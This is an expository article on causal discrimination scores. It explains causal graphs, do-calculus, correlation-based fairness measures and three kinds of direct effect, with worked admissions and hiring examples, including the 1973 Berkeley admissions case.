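# Causal discrimination scores: estimating the direct effect of a protected attribute on a decision

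## Causal graphs and the question they are asked about a decision

A causal discrimination score is a numerical answer to a question a rejected applicant might ask: would the decision have been different if only my sex had been different? The same question applies to race, age or any other legally protected characteristic, and to decisions about hiring, lending or university admission. The score is the probability of a favourable decision with the characteristic set to one value, minus the probability with it set to the other, while everything else the decision depends on stays the same.

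*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) quotes a 1996 ruling in an American employment case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, according to which the central question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same".

A university's records show what happened to a woman who applied, but not what would have happened if the same applicant had been a man. The men in the records also differ from her in other ways, such as the subjects they applied for. Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination is a causal question, which cannot be settled from the data alone. Settling it also takes some knowledge of the process that produced the data, and a causal graph is a way of writing that knowledge down.

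A is the protected attribute, with A=0 for the protected group (women, in the example below) and A=1 for the comparison group (men). Y is the decision, with Y=1 if it is favourable. X is the set of other variables relevant to the decision.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is direct when the protected attribute itself influences the decision. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) describes it as treating people less favourably than others in a comparable situation explicitly because they belong to a protected group. For example, a bank discriminates directly if it turns down a well-qualified borrower only because of the borrower's demographic identity (*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2022).

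Discrimination is indirect when the attribute affects the decision through other variables, so that a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than another. A lender that refuses service to certain zip codes can turn away mostly people of one race without knowing anyone's race. An admissions committee that never learns applicants' gender can still admit women at a lower rate if women apply more often to the majors with few places. Not every such route is unfair. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls discrimination indirect when the influence runs through a proxy for the attribute, and explainable when it runs through a variable that legitimately accounts for the difference. The graph doesn't show which variables are legitimate, so someone has to decide that separately.

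### The graph of an admissions process

Zhang and colleagues work with a toy university that has four variables: the applicant's gender, the major applied for, a test score and the decision. Gender affects the choice of major. Major and test score both affect admission. Gender has nothing to do with the test score. Whether gender also affects admission directly is the point in dispute, so the graph includes that arrow and leaves its strength open:

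gender → major → admission ← test score

gender → admission

Each variable is a node, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects directly. Gender, major and test score are the parents of admission because each has an arrow into it. A variable's descendants are the variables one can reach from it by following arrows forwards, so major and admission are descendants of gender, while only admission is a descendant of test score. A variable's ancestors are the variables it descends from. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

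The legal distinction can be restated in these terms. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), direct discrimination requires that the attribute be a parent of the decision. Indirect discrimination requires a mediator, a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. The paper also includes spurious discrimination, where the attribute and the decision correlate because of a common cause. The admissions graph has no such cause, because nothing in it affects gender.

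### Chains, forks and colliders

Correlation can travel along a path against the arrows as well as with them. Whether a path transmits correlation depends on which variables one conditions on, that is, holds constant by comparing only cases that share the same value. One can work this out for a path of any length by looking at how the arrows meet at each node between its ends.

In a chain such as gender → major → admission, gender influences admission through major. This path creates a correlation between gender and admission as long as majors vary. Among applicants to a single major, the path creates no correlation, because the major is the same whatever the applicant's gender.

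A fork has arrows leading out of the middle variable, as in major ← gender → admission. If gender affects admission directly, major and admission correlate partly because gender influences both, and this part of the correlation would exist even if the university ignored majors. Gender is then a confounder of major and admission, and conditioning on it closes the path.

A collider behaves in the opposite way. In major → admission ← test score, two arrows enter the middle variable, and the path carries no correlation until somebody conditions on that variable. Test scores are unrelated to majors among all applicants, but they can be related among admitted students, since a student who got in with a poor score probably applied to a major that admits more freely. Conditioning on a consequence of admission, such as enrolment, has a similar but weaker effect. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with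 Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving race and pay. Race and salary both influence the suburb where a person lives, so comparing only people from the same suburb introduces a correlation between race and salary that no employer caused. This correlation can mask a real effect of race on pay.

The general test is called d-separation (the d is for "directional"). A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, then Z d-separates them, and the graph implies that they are independent given Z.

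In the admissions graph, two paths connect gender and test score: gender → admission ← test score, and gender → major → admission ← test score. Admission is a collider on both, so both are blocked when no variable is conditioned on, and gender and test score are independent among applicants. Restricting the data to admitted students conditions on admission and opens both paths. A researcher who has only the student register might then find that women have higher or lower scores than men, even though the applicant pool has no such difference.

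### Observing an attribute and setting it

d-separation concerns what one can learn about a variable by observing another. The applicant's question is about changing something. The two come apart in a way that ordinary probability notation cannot express, which is why causal inference has a symbol of its own, do.

One can think of the graph as a set of equations, one for each variable, as Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, does. Admission is some function of gender, major, test score and a random disturbance that stands for everything the graph leaves out. Major is a function of gender and another disturbance. To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and put a fixed value in its place, while all the other equations stay as they were. On the graph, this erases the arrows into that variable and keeps the arrows out of it. P(Y=1 | A=1) is then the admission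 rate among applicants who happen to be men. P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is the rate that would result if A were 1 for every applicant. (Whether it makes sense to speak of setting someone's sex is a serious question with a section of its own below.)

*Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a numerical example of the difference. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines, but the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 when she eats a banana and 0.12 when she does not, because eating one is evidence of the deficiency. If a coin toss decided whether she ate a banana, eating one would no longer be evidence of the deficiency.

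How can one compute the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out? Pearl's back-door criterion covers many cases. A set of variables Z satisfies it, for the effect of A on Y, under two conditions:

- no member of Z is a descendant of A;
- Z blocks every path between A and Y that has an arrow pointing into A.

Paths of this sort enter A "through the back door", and they carry correlation that A did not produce. If Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the total effect:

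P(Y=y | do(A=a)) = Σ_z P(Y=y | A=a, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

The formula takes the probability of the outcome within each stratum of Z and averages these probabilities, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population. Plain conditioning would weight the strata by their share among cases with A=a, which causes the bias. For Cheryl, the deficiency is the only back-door variable. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 whether the banana is set to "eaten" or "not eaten". The total effect is therefore zero, although the observed probabilities differ by more than 0.5.

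In the admissions graph, gender has no parents, so there are no back-door paths to block and Z can be empty. Intervening on gender therefore gives the same result as conditioning on it, as *Capuchin* (2019) notes for its own college example, where gender also has no parents. The raw difference in admission rates between men and women is thus the total effect of gender.

But the total effect is the wrong quantity for the rejected applicant, because it combines gender's direct effect on admission with its effect through major. The criterion's first condition rules out adjusting for major, which is a descendant of gender. Isolating the direct effect requires holding major fixed as well.

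### The rules of do-calculus

Holding several variables fixed at once produces expressions with several do-operators. The do-calculus simplifies these expressions using three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* sets out in full. Each rule allows a substitution when a d-separation holds in an altered copy of the graph. Below, R is the result whose probability we want, S the variables already set by intervention, W the variables we only observe, and Z the variables that a rule adds, removes, or switches between observed and set by intervention. Each may be a set, and S and W may be empty.

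**Rule 1** lets one add or drop an observation:

P(r | do(s), z, w) = P(r | do(s), w)

The condition is that S and W together d-separate R from Z in the graph without the arrows into S. This is conditional independence after an intervention on S. For example, if every applicant's gender were set to female, knowing an applicant's test score would still not help predict the major.

**Rule 2** lets one exchange an action for an observation:

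P(r | do(s), do(z), w) = P(r | do(s), z, w)

Here S and W must d-separate R from Z in the graph without the arrows into S and without the arrows out of Z. Removing the arrows out of Z leaves only its back-door paths, so if these are all blocked, observing Z gives the same distribution of R as intervening on Z. This is why P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) equals P(Y=1 | A=1) in the admissions graph.

**Rule 3** lets one add or drop an action:

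P(r | do(s), do(z), w) = P(r | do(s), w)

The altered graph lacks the arrows into S and into those members of Z that are not ancestors of anything in W. If S and W d-separate R from Z in this graph, then setting Z has no effect on R. For example, assigning every applicant to computer science would not change the proportion of women among them, so P(A=0 | do(major)) = P(A=0). But observing that someone chose computer science may still be good evidence of that person's gender.

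The analyst applies the rules repeatedly until no do-operator remains. The result is a formula in ordinary probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from records. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, calls a causal quantity identifiable when any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same observed probabilities must also give the same value for that quantity. In 2006, Huang and Valtorta and, independently, Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are complete for causal effects, meaning that if no sequence of them removes the do-operators, the observational data do not determine the effect.

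That result holds when the joint distribution of all the observed variables is known, but it does not extend to every combination of partial data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives an example with four observed variables and one hidden variable. In it, three two-variable tables determine the joint distribution of another pair, but no sequence of the do-calculus rules derives it. An auditor with full case files can rely on the older theorem, but if only separate tables have been published, such as gender by major and major by admission, a failed derivation does not prove that no answer exists.

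### What a graph assumes

All of this machinery takes the graph as given, and drawing one commits the author to more than may be obvious.

The Markov condition states that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. It is what connects arrows to probabilities, and it lets one write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable. For admissions, with m for major and t for test score:

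P(a, m, t, y) = P(a) · P(t) · P(m | a) · P(y | a, m, t)

Intervening on gender deletes the factor P(a) and leaves the other factors unchanged. The Markov condition can fail when the graph omits a common cause of two variables. It can also fail, as the *Causal Models* entry notes, when a variable is too coarse. Suppose the university's file groups thirty majors into "science" and "other". Within each category, gender may still help predict the exact major and, through it, the decision. Gender would then appear to affect the decision directly when it does not.

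Acyclicity means that no variable is its own ancestor. *Causal Diagrams* (2017) describes this as the absence of a feedback loop. Admissions do have feedback, since fewer women may apply to a department next year if it admits few this year. An acyclic graph can represent this only if this year's applications and next year's are separate variables.

Pearl's 1995 paper calls the assumptions in a causal diagram "negative causal assertions", because the missing links convey them. The admissions graph has no arrow from gender to test score, which encodes the assumption that gender does not affect scores. It also shows no common cause of major and test score, which rules out, for instance, that better schools both raise scores and steer pupils toward engineering. Including an arrow is a much weaker assumption, since its effect may turn out to be zero.

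The data can only partly check these assertions. A chain from gender through major to admission implies the same independences as the reversed chain, or as a fork with major in the middle. Common sense rules out both alternatives here, since nobody's choice of major determines their gender. The standard real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Fair Enough?* (2023) concludes that the committees did not discriminate directly, because the gender disparity disappears after accounting for department choice. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) stresses that the same joint distribution could have come from a process in which gender acts directly on admission or from one in which it acts only on department choice. The conclusion that there was no direct discrimination therefore depends on the graph, including its assumption that no hidden factor influences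 both department choice and admission. More records would not remove this dependence, because, as Pearl's 2009 survey observes, sensitivity to a causal assumption remains substantial regardless of sample size.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which variables the graph includes. If the committee reads personal statements, and men and women tend to write them differently, then adding the statement as a fifth variable would turn part of the direct effect, gender → admission, into an indirect one, gender → statement → admission. Gender's actual influence on admission would be the same in both graphs.

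### The score

With the do-operator in hand, the applicant's question translates almost word for word. "If only my sex had been different" is an intervention on A. "Only" means that everything else stays put, so it calls for a second intervention that holds the other variables at chosen values x. In the admissions graph X consists of major and test score, and fixing major cuts the arrow from gender to major. Whatever difference then remains must have come along the direct arrow. This quantity is the controlled direct effect. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) uses it to tell A → Y apart from A → X → Y in disparities between demographic groups, and Xu and colleagues adopt it, under the name of fairness score, as their measure of whether a decision is fair. Since the definition contains nothing but do-operators and probabilities, the three rules apply to it directly. The discrimination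 score at x is

P(Y=1 | do(A=1), do(X=x)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0), do(X=x))

A positive score means that the protected group is at a disadvantage. Each x has its own score, so the score for computer science applicants with low test scores may differ from the score for electrical engineering applicants with high test scores. If the score for the computer science applicants is 0.10, then changing gender from female to male while holding major and test score fixed raises the probability of admission by ten percentage points.

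## Disparity measures based on correlation

The discrimination score compares two interventions, but a university's records contain only observations. According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, the most widely used fairness measures use only observations. They compare the two groups' success rates or error rates and don't require a causal graph.

### Five measures

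The simplest is the risk difference, which is the favourable-decision rate of the comparison group minus that of the protected group:

P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)

Computing the difference in success rates between the groups takes four counts: the number of applicants and the number of successes in each group. If the difference is zero, the decision satisfies what the machine-learning literature calls demographic or statistical parity. Zhang and colleagues disregard differences below a threshold that depends on the law, and cite the threshold of five percentage points in British sex discrimination legislation of 1975.

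The selection-rate ratio uses the same four counts but divides one rate by the other:

P(Y=1 | A=0) / P(Y=1 | A=1)

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the usual minimum for the ratio of success rates as 0.8, the "80% rule" of disparate-impact law (the American law on indirect discrimination). A disparity can be small when measured by the difference in rates but large when measured by their ratio. Success rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points but have a ratio of about 0.89, which passes the 80% rule.

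An auditor can also compare like with like. The risk difference within a stratum s of some variable S is

P(Y=1 | A=1, S=s) − P(Y=1 | A=0, S=s)

This requires a record of S for every applicant and members of both groups in each stratum. The result equals the discrimination score if S contains the right variables, but the calculation does not show which variables those are.

With many variables the strata become thin, and analysts often turn to regression. They fit an equation such as

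Y = β₀ + β_A·A + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + error

to individual records. The coefficient β_A is the gap that remains between men and women with the same values of the X variables. Without any X variables it equals the risk difference. With them it is still one number for all strata, so a gap that favours men in one stratum can cancel a gap that favours women in another.

Equalized odds is a condition on the mistakes a classifier makes, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced. Let O be the outcome that the classifier tries to predict, with O=1 if a borrower would repay a loan. (Hardt and colleagues write Y for this, but here Y is the decision.) The classifier's output Ŷ satisfies equalized odds if

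P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, O=o) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, O=o) for o = 0 and o = 1

Equalized odds requires that both groups have the same chance of a loan among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity because a bank could achieve it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also objected that if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect prediction of repayment violates demographic parity, whereas it always satisfies equalized odds.

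But equalized odds needs the true outcomes, which are often missing. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Success rates are still available in such cases. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that statistical parity is equivalent to a measure of how well a selection represents the population, one already used when outcomes are known only for some people.

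### A gap that runs through major

Zhang and colleagues made up figures for their toy university. In them, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to computer science (CS) or electrical engineering (EE):

| Test score and major | Women applying | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Men's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, CS | 450 | 20% | 150 | 20% |
| Low, EE | 150 | 40% | 450 | 40% |
| High, CS | 300 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
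| High, EE | 100 | 70% | 300 | 70% |

The university admits 37% of the women (370) and 47% of the men (470), so the risk difference is 0.10. (The paper's text gives the men's rate as 46%, but the cells add up to 47%.) The selection-rate ratio is 0.37/0.47, or about 0.79, which just fails the 80% rule.

To be fair to the university, an auditor might compare applicants with similar test scores. Among those with low scores, the university admits 25% of the women and 35% of the men. Among those with high scores, it admits 55% of the women and 65% of the men. The ten-point gap in both groups looks like strong evidence of discrimination, but it disappears when the auditor compares applicants within each major. CS admits 32% of both women and men, and EE admits 52% of both.

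The whole gap arises because three quarters of the women apply to CS, against one quarter of the men, and the admission rate in CS is 20 points lower: (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.20 = 0.10. Test scores explain none of it, because 40% of each sex has a high score. Within each score band, women apply to CS three times as often as men, so the gap is the same as in the whole population. On the graph, the correlation comes from the path gender → major → admission, which does not include test score.

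Regression gives the same results. The coefficient on gender is 0.10 when gender is the only variable, still 0.10 after the analyst adds test score, and 0 after adding major. A report that the gap "persists after controlling for test scores" would be true, but it would not be evidence of direct discrimination.

The 1973 Berkeley admissions have a similar structure. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports that 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and that 44% of the men and 35% of the women were admitted. In the six largest departments combined, the admission rate for women was 14 points lower than for men. About half of the men who applied to these departments chose two that admitted more than 60% of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, by as much as 20 points (82% against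 62%), and a rate three or four points lower in the other two. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department's admission rates by its share of all applicants, for both men and women, and gets averages of 39% for men and 43% for women. Adjusting for department therefore reverses the gap at Berkeley, whereas it only closes the gap in the toy example.

A real effect can also leave no gap. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* gives the example of a system that fires teachers, and considers whether having a class of weak pupils raises a teacher's risk. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes are weak or strong. Yet in high-income neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones. Most weak classes are in low-income neighbourhoods, where the system fires hardly anyone,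 which lowers the average for weak classes. Neighbourhood is a confounder, and adjusting for it gives firing rates of 13% for teachers with weak classes and 4.4% for those with strong ones.

### Two worlds with the same data

A better choice of strata solved the problem in these examples, but no statistic can always find the right strata from the data alone. Hardt and colleagues showed this by constructing two hypothetical scenarios that produce exactly the same data.

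In both worlds, a lender scores applicants from two groups of equal size. The groups are A=−1 and A=+1, and the outcome O is +1 for repayment and −1 for default. The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability.

- In the first world, group membership affects repayment: P(O=1 | A=a) = σ(2a), which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. The lender has a financial record F, which equals O plus standard normal noise. The best score for predicting repayment is R = A + F, so the lender uses group membership directly.
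- In the second world, group membership affects income, and repayment depends only on income: P(O=1 | income) = σ(2 × income). Within group a, income follows a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a+1 with probability σ(2a) and a−1 otherwise. The best score is R = income.

The joint distribution of group, score and outcome is the same in both worlds. In the first world R is A + O + noise, so within group a its mean is a+1 for people who repay and a−1 for people who default, and a share σ(2a) repays. Income in the second world has the same distribution within each group. The probability of repayment given the score is also the same. In the first world, group membership contributes 2A to the log-odds of repayment and the financial record contributes 2F, which add up to 2R, so the probability is σ(2R), as in the second world.

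In both worlds, if the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, it approves 92% of one group and 8% of the other. Among people who would repay, it approves 98% of the first group and 50% of the second. Any other quantity computed from these three variables must also be the same in both worlds.

The direct effects differ, however. Changing A from −1 to +1 raises the score by 2 in the first world if the financial record stays fixed, but in the second world changing A while income stays fixed does not change it. Enforcing equalized odds would also have opposite consequences in the two worlds. The best score that satisfies it is R − A in both. In the first world this equals F, so the lender stops using group membership. In the second it equals income minus A, so a lender who had ignored group membership has to start using it.

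We cannot tell the two worlds apart from the applicants' other data alone. Either world can contain both a column equal to R and a column equal to R − A, so we also need outside knowledge, for instance that the first column is income and that income determines repayment.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, generalized the example to a theorem about causal graphs. They call a variable "resolving" if one accepts the attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory, as one might for department choice at Berkeley. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. According to the theorem, no criterion based only on the joint distribution can in general determine whether the best predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

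"In general" matters because the two worlds match only if the numbers are exactly right. In the first world, group membership affects repayment, yet the two are independent given the score. Many methods for learning graphs from data assume faithfulness, which rules out independences that the graph does not imply. Under that assumption, data can sometimes distinguish two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. The reply seems right for this example, because the best score already contains everything that group membership reveals about repayment, so the extra independence results from good prediction rather than coincidence.

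### Splitting the observed gap

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, assume a causal graph and derive a formula that splits the whole gap into a direct, an indirect and a spurious part. In their graph, W stands for the mediators and Z for the common causes of the attribute and the decision.

The formula is easiest to follow as a route from the women's admission rate to the men's, in three steps. The first gives women the men's chance of admission at each combination of w and z, and leaves their mediators and background as they are:

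Direct = Σ [P(Y=1 | A=1, w, z) − P(Y=1 | A=0, w, z)] · P(w | A=0, z) · P(z | A=0)

The second step also gives them the men's distribution of mediators:

Indirect = Σ P(Y=1 | A=1, w, z) · [P(w | A=1, z) − P(w | A=0, z)] · P(z | A=0)

The last step replaces the distribution of common causes:

Spurious = Σ P(Y=1 | A=1, w, z) · P(w | A=1, z) · [P(z | A=1) − P(z | A=0)]

The sums run over all values of w and z. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel and the three parts add up to the risk difference. This holds for any data, but the parts have a causal interpretation only if the graph is correct and no hidden variable is a common cause of two or more variables in it. Under those conditions, the bracket in the first line is the discrimination score at (w, z), and the direct part is the average of this score over the women's values of w and z, which is a natural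 direct effect.

For the toy university, the direct part is zero because each major admits both sexes at the same rate. The indirect part is 0.32 × (0.25 − 0.75) + 0.52 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10. The spurious part is zero because nothing in the graph causes gender.

A second version of the formula starts from the men's rate, and its parts can differ in size from those of the first. In a linear model the two versions agree, and the direct part is the coefficient on A in a regression that also includes W and Z.

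Zhang and Bareinboim also simulate a company that hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The hiring gap between believers and non-believers is 100 points, although religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring. In another simulation, the gap is below one point because direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each cancel out.

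The split can also be used to predict the effect of a policy. In a third example, a gap of 0.352 consists of 0.231 spurious, 0.075 direct and 0.046 indirect. (The paper's printed sum swaps the spurious and indirect figures, but its policy results match the values given here.) Ending direct discrimination would reduce the gap to 0.277, and removing the spurious part would reduce it to 0.121.

### The case for the raw gap

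All of this depends on the graph, which people can disagree about. The university might dispute whether to adjust for major, but it can hardly dispute that it admitted 370 women and 470 men. Hardt and colleagues chose measures that ignore causal structure partly for this reason. The formula behind a credit score and the data used to build it are often not public, and accounting for causal structure would require subjective judgments about individual features.

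Graphs inferred from data, a process called causal discovery, are not much more reliable. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three causal discovery procedures on the same variables from a standard income dataset. Pathways relevant to fairness could be present, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. The difference in income between men and women in the dataset does not depend on the procedure. Zanna and colleagues value statistical criteria because they make it possible to measure disparities without a complete account of how those disparities arise, but add that an observed difference does not by itself establish discrimination.

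Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, is more critical, arguing that measures based on association can detect and describe a disparity but cannot uncover the mechanism behind it, even with unlimited data. The two-worlds example supports this argument. This limitation is a good reason not to call a raw gap direct discrimination, but a much weaker reason not to measure the gap, since people have to notice a disparity before they look for its mechanism.

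A raw gap can also reveal unequal outcomes that the discrimination score leaves out. Suppose the toy university's advisers steer women towards CS, or the university keeps places in CS scarce because women apply there. The figures in the table could be the same, with no direct effect of gender on admission in any stratum and 100 fewer women than men admitted. Zhang and colleagues call a discrimination lawsuit based on this gap groundless. That is correct for direct discrimination, the only kind their paper considers, but a plaintiff challenging how the university divides places between majors would start from the same ten-point gap.

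## Three meanings of "direct effect"

A discrimination score is a direct effect with an applicant's other characteristics held at one set of values x. An auditor who wants a single figure for a whole company has to choose which values to use. The auditor can give all applicants the same values or leave each applicant with their own. These choices can produce quite different figures from the same records.

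### One company's hiring

Suppose a company receives applications from equal numbers of women and men. The only other variable is qualification, M, which is high for 40% of the women and 60% of the men. As in the admissions graph, nothing causes sex, and no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once:

sex → qualification → hiring

sex → hiring

| Qualification | Share of women | Women's hiring rate | Share of men | Men's hiring rate |
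|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The company hires 32% of the women and 50% of the men, a gap of 18 percentage points. Because sex has no causes in this example, the gap equals the total effect, P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0)). This means that if every applicant had been born male, with the qualifications they would then have had, the company would have hired a share 18 percentage points higher than if every applicant had been born female.

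The controlled direct effect (CDE) fixes qualification as well. With no other variables in the graph, its value at qualification m, CDE(m), is the discrimination score. It is 0 at low qualification, where sex makes no difference to hiring, and 0.20 at high qualification. If every applicant were highly qualified, the hiring rate would be 20 percentage points higher if they were all men than if they were all women.

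Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, reduce these answers to one by averaging them over the qualifications of all applicants. They call the result the weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE):

WCDE = Σ_m CDE(m) · P(M=m)

Half of all applicants are highly qualified, so the WCDE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If each applicant had a qualification level drawn at random from the whole pool, being a man instead of a woman would raise the chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points.

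The women who applied are less qualified than the whole pool, however. Pearl's natural direct effect (NDE) leaves their qualifications as they are. Writing it down takes more than the do-operator. Let M(a) be the qualification an applicant would have if their sex were a, and Y(a, m) the decision they would get with sex a and qualification m. With E for the average over applicants,

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

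Both terms use the qualification the applicant would have as a woman, and they differ only in the sex the company responds to. The result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. If the company had treated the women's applications as though they came from men, it would have hired 40% of the women instead of 32%.

Pearl considers the opposite change, interpreting the NDE as the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as if they came from women. At this company, that would lower the men's rate by 12 points, from 50% to 38%. He regards the NDE as a literal translation of the court's test in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, because "everything else" keeps the value it already had. For a single applicant whose qualification is known, the CDE at that qualification is an equally good translation, but the two effects differ when averaged over people.

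The NDE averages over all applicants, including the men, each with the qualification they would have had as a woman. The counterfactual direct effect, which is the direct part of Zhang and Bareinboim's split of the observed gap, averages over one group only, for instance the people who are in fact women:

P(Y(1, M(0))=1 | A=0) − P(Y(0, M(0))=1 | A=0)

This measures how much more often the company would have hired the women who actually applied if it had thought they were men and their qualifications had stayed the same. In this example it is again 8 points, and it equals the NDE whenever no back-door path connects sex and hiring.

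*Causal Fairness Analysis* gives an example where the two differ. At a startup, men have a 20-point advantage among younger applicants, and women have a 20-point advantage among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the NDE is exactly zero. But sex and age share a common cause, and about 59% of the women are young, so being male would have raised the hiring rate for the women who applied by about 3.5 points (the paper gives 3.6). The discrimination score also holds age fixed, so it is 0.20 for younger applicants and −0.20 for older ones.

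### Why the numbers differ

If M is 1 for high qualification and 0 for low, a single equation describes the company's hiring:

P(Y=1) = 0.2 + 0.3·M + 0.2·A·M

The last term is an interaction, so the effect of sex depends on qualification. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 0.2·M, so any average direct effect is 0.2 times an average of M. That average is 0.4 for women, 0.5 for all applicants and 0.6 for men, which gives direct effects of 8, 10 and 12 points. *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026) gives the general form, in which the NDE averages the same contrast as the population-wide measure, but over the mediator's distribution under A=0.

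The WCDE therefore depends on who applies. If men made up 80% of the applicants and nothing else in the table changed, 56% of applicants would be highly qualified and the WCDE would rise to 11.2 points, even though the company would treat each applicant as before. The NDE would stay at 8 points.

Now suppose that men also had a 20-point advantage at low qualification, where the company would hire 40% of men and 20% of women. There would then be no interaction, and both CDEs, the WCDE and the NDE would all be 20 points. The total effect would be 26 points, and the other 6 would come through qualification. The three direct-effect measures always agree in a linear model without interactions. They can differ in a logistic regression even without an interaction term, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 5%.

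### Adding up to the gap

The natural indirect effect, the counterpart of the natural direct effect, measures how the hiring rate would change if the women's qualifications changed but their treatment did not. If the women had the men's qualifications and the company still treated them as women, it would hire 38% of them, 6 points more than now. The direct effect of 8 points and the indirect effect of 6 points add up to 14, which is 4 points short of the total effect. The other 4 points come from the interaction, because better qualifications raise a woman's chance of being hired by more if the company treats her as a man.

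The parts add up to the whole gap if the second step starts where the first ended, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's formula. Treating the women as men raises their hiring rate from 32% to 40%, and then giving them the men's qualifications raises it to 50%. This splits the 18-point gap into 8 points from treatment and 10 from qualifications. If the steps are taken in the opposite order, qualifications account for 6 points and treatment for 12. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls the 8 points the "pure" direct effect and the 12 points the "total" direct effect.

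The total effect cannot be split this way using the CDE. Subtracting the CDE from the total effect leaves an "indirect effect" of 18 points at low qualification and −2 points at high qualification. The remainder can be non-zero even when there is no indirect effect. If half of each sex were highly qualified, the total effect would be 10 points, all of it direct, but subtracting the CDE at high qualification would leave −10 points.

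This is the main argument for the natural and counterfactual versions. *Causal Fairness Analysis* aims to attribute an observed disparity to the mechanisms behind it, so that a court can excuse the part that business necessity justifies. The counterfactual effects do this even when sex and hiring share a common cause, because a spurious effect accounts for the rest of the disparity. They are also suited to counting lost jobs. Among 1,000 female applicants, an effect of 8 percentage points means that the company hired 80 fewer than if it had treated them as men. The WCDE would give a loss of 100, but for a group of women better qualified than those who applied.

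The choice of reference group is a problem when predicting a policy's effect. Pearl suggested that the indirect effect predicts the gap that would remain if employers could no longer learn an applicant's sex. For this company, the prediction is 6 points with women as the reference group and 10 points with men. Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, objects that the prediction should not depend on a reference group, and proposes applying the average of the women's and men's hiring rates at each qualification to everybody. That gives 8 points. The matching direct effect is the WCDE, and here the two add up to 18, but only because equal numbers of women and men applied. With 80% men they would add up to 20.4. The objection seems right, but averaging doesn't fully answer it. A company that can't see applicants' sex might adopt its standard for women, its standard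 for men, or something in between, and its past records don't show which.

### What each effect requires

Natural effects cost more in assumptions. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists four kinds of confounding that an analyst has to rule out or adjust for:

- common causes of the attribute and the decision;
- common causes of the mediator and the decision;
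- common causes of the attribute and the mediator;
- common causes of the mediator and the decision that the attribute itself affects.

The CDE requires dealing with the first two kinds, and natural effects require all four. (How to adjust for them is the subject of the next section.)

Natural effects also combine two hypothetical worlds. Y(1, M(0)) is the decision about a man who has the qualification he would have had as a woman. To compute its average from data, analysts usually make the cross-world assumption that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) within strata of the background variables, even when a and a′ differ.

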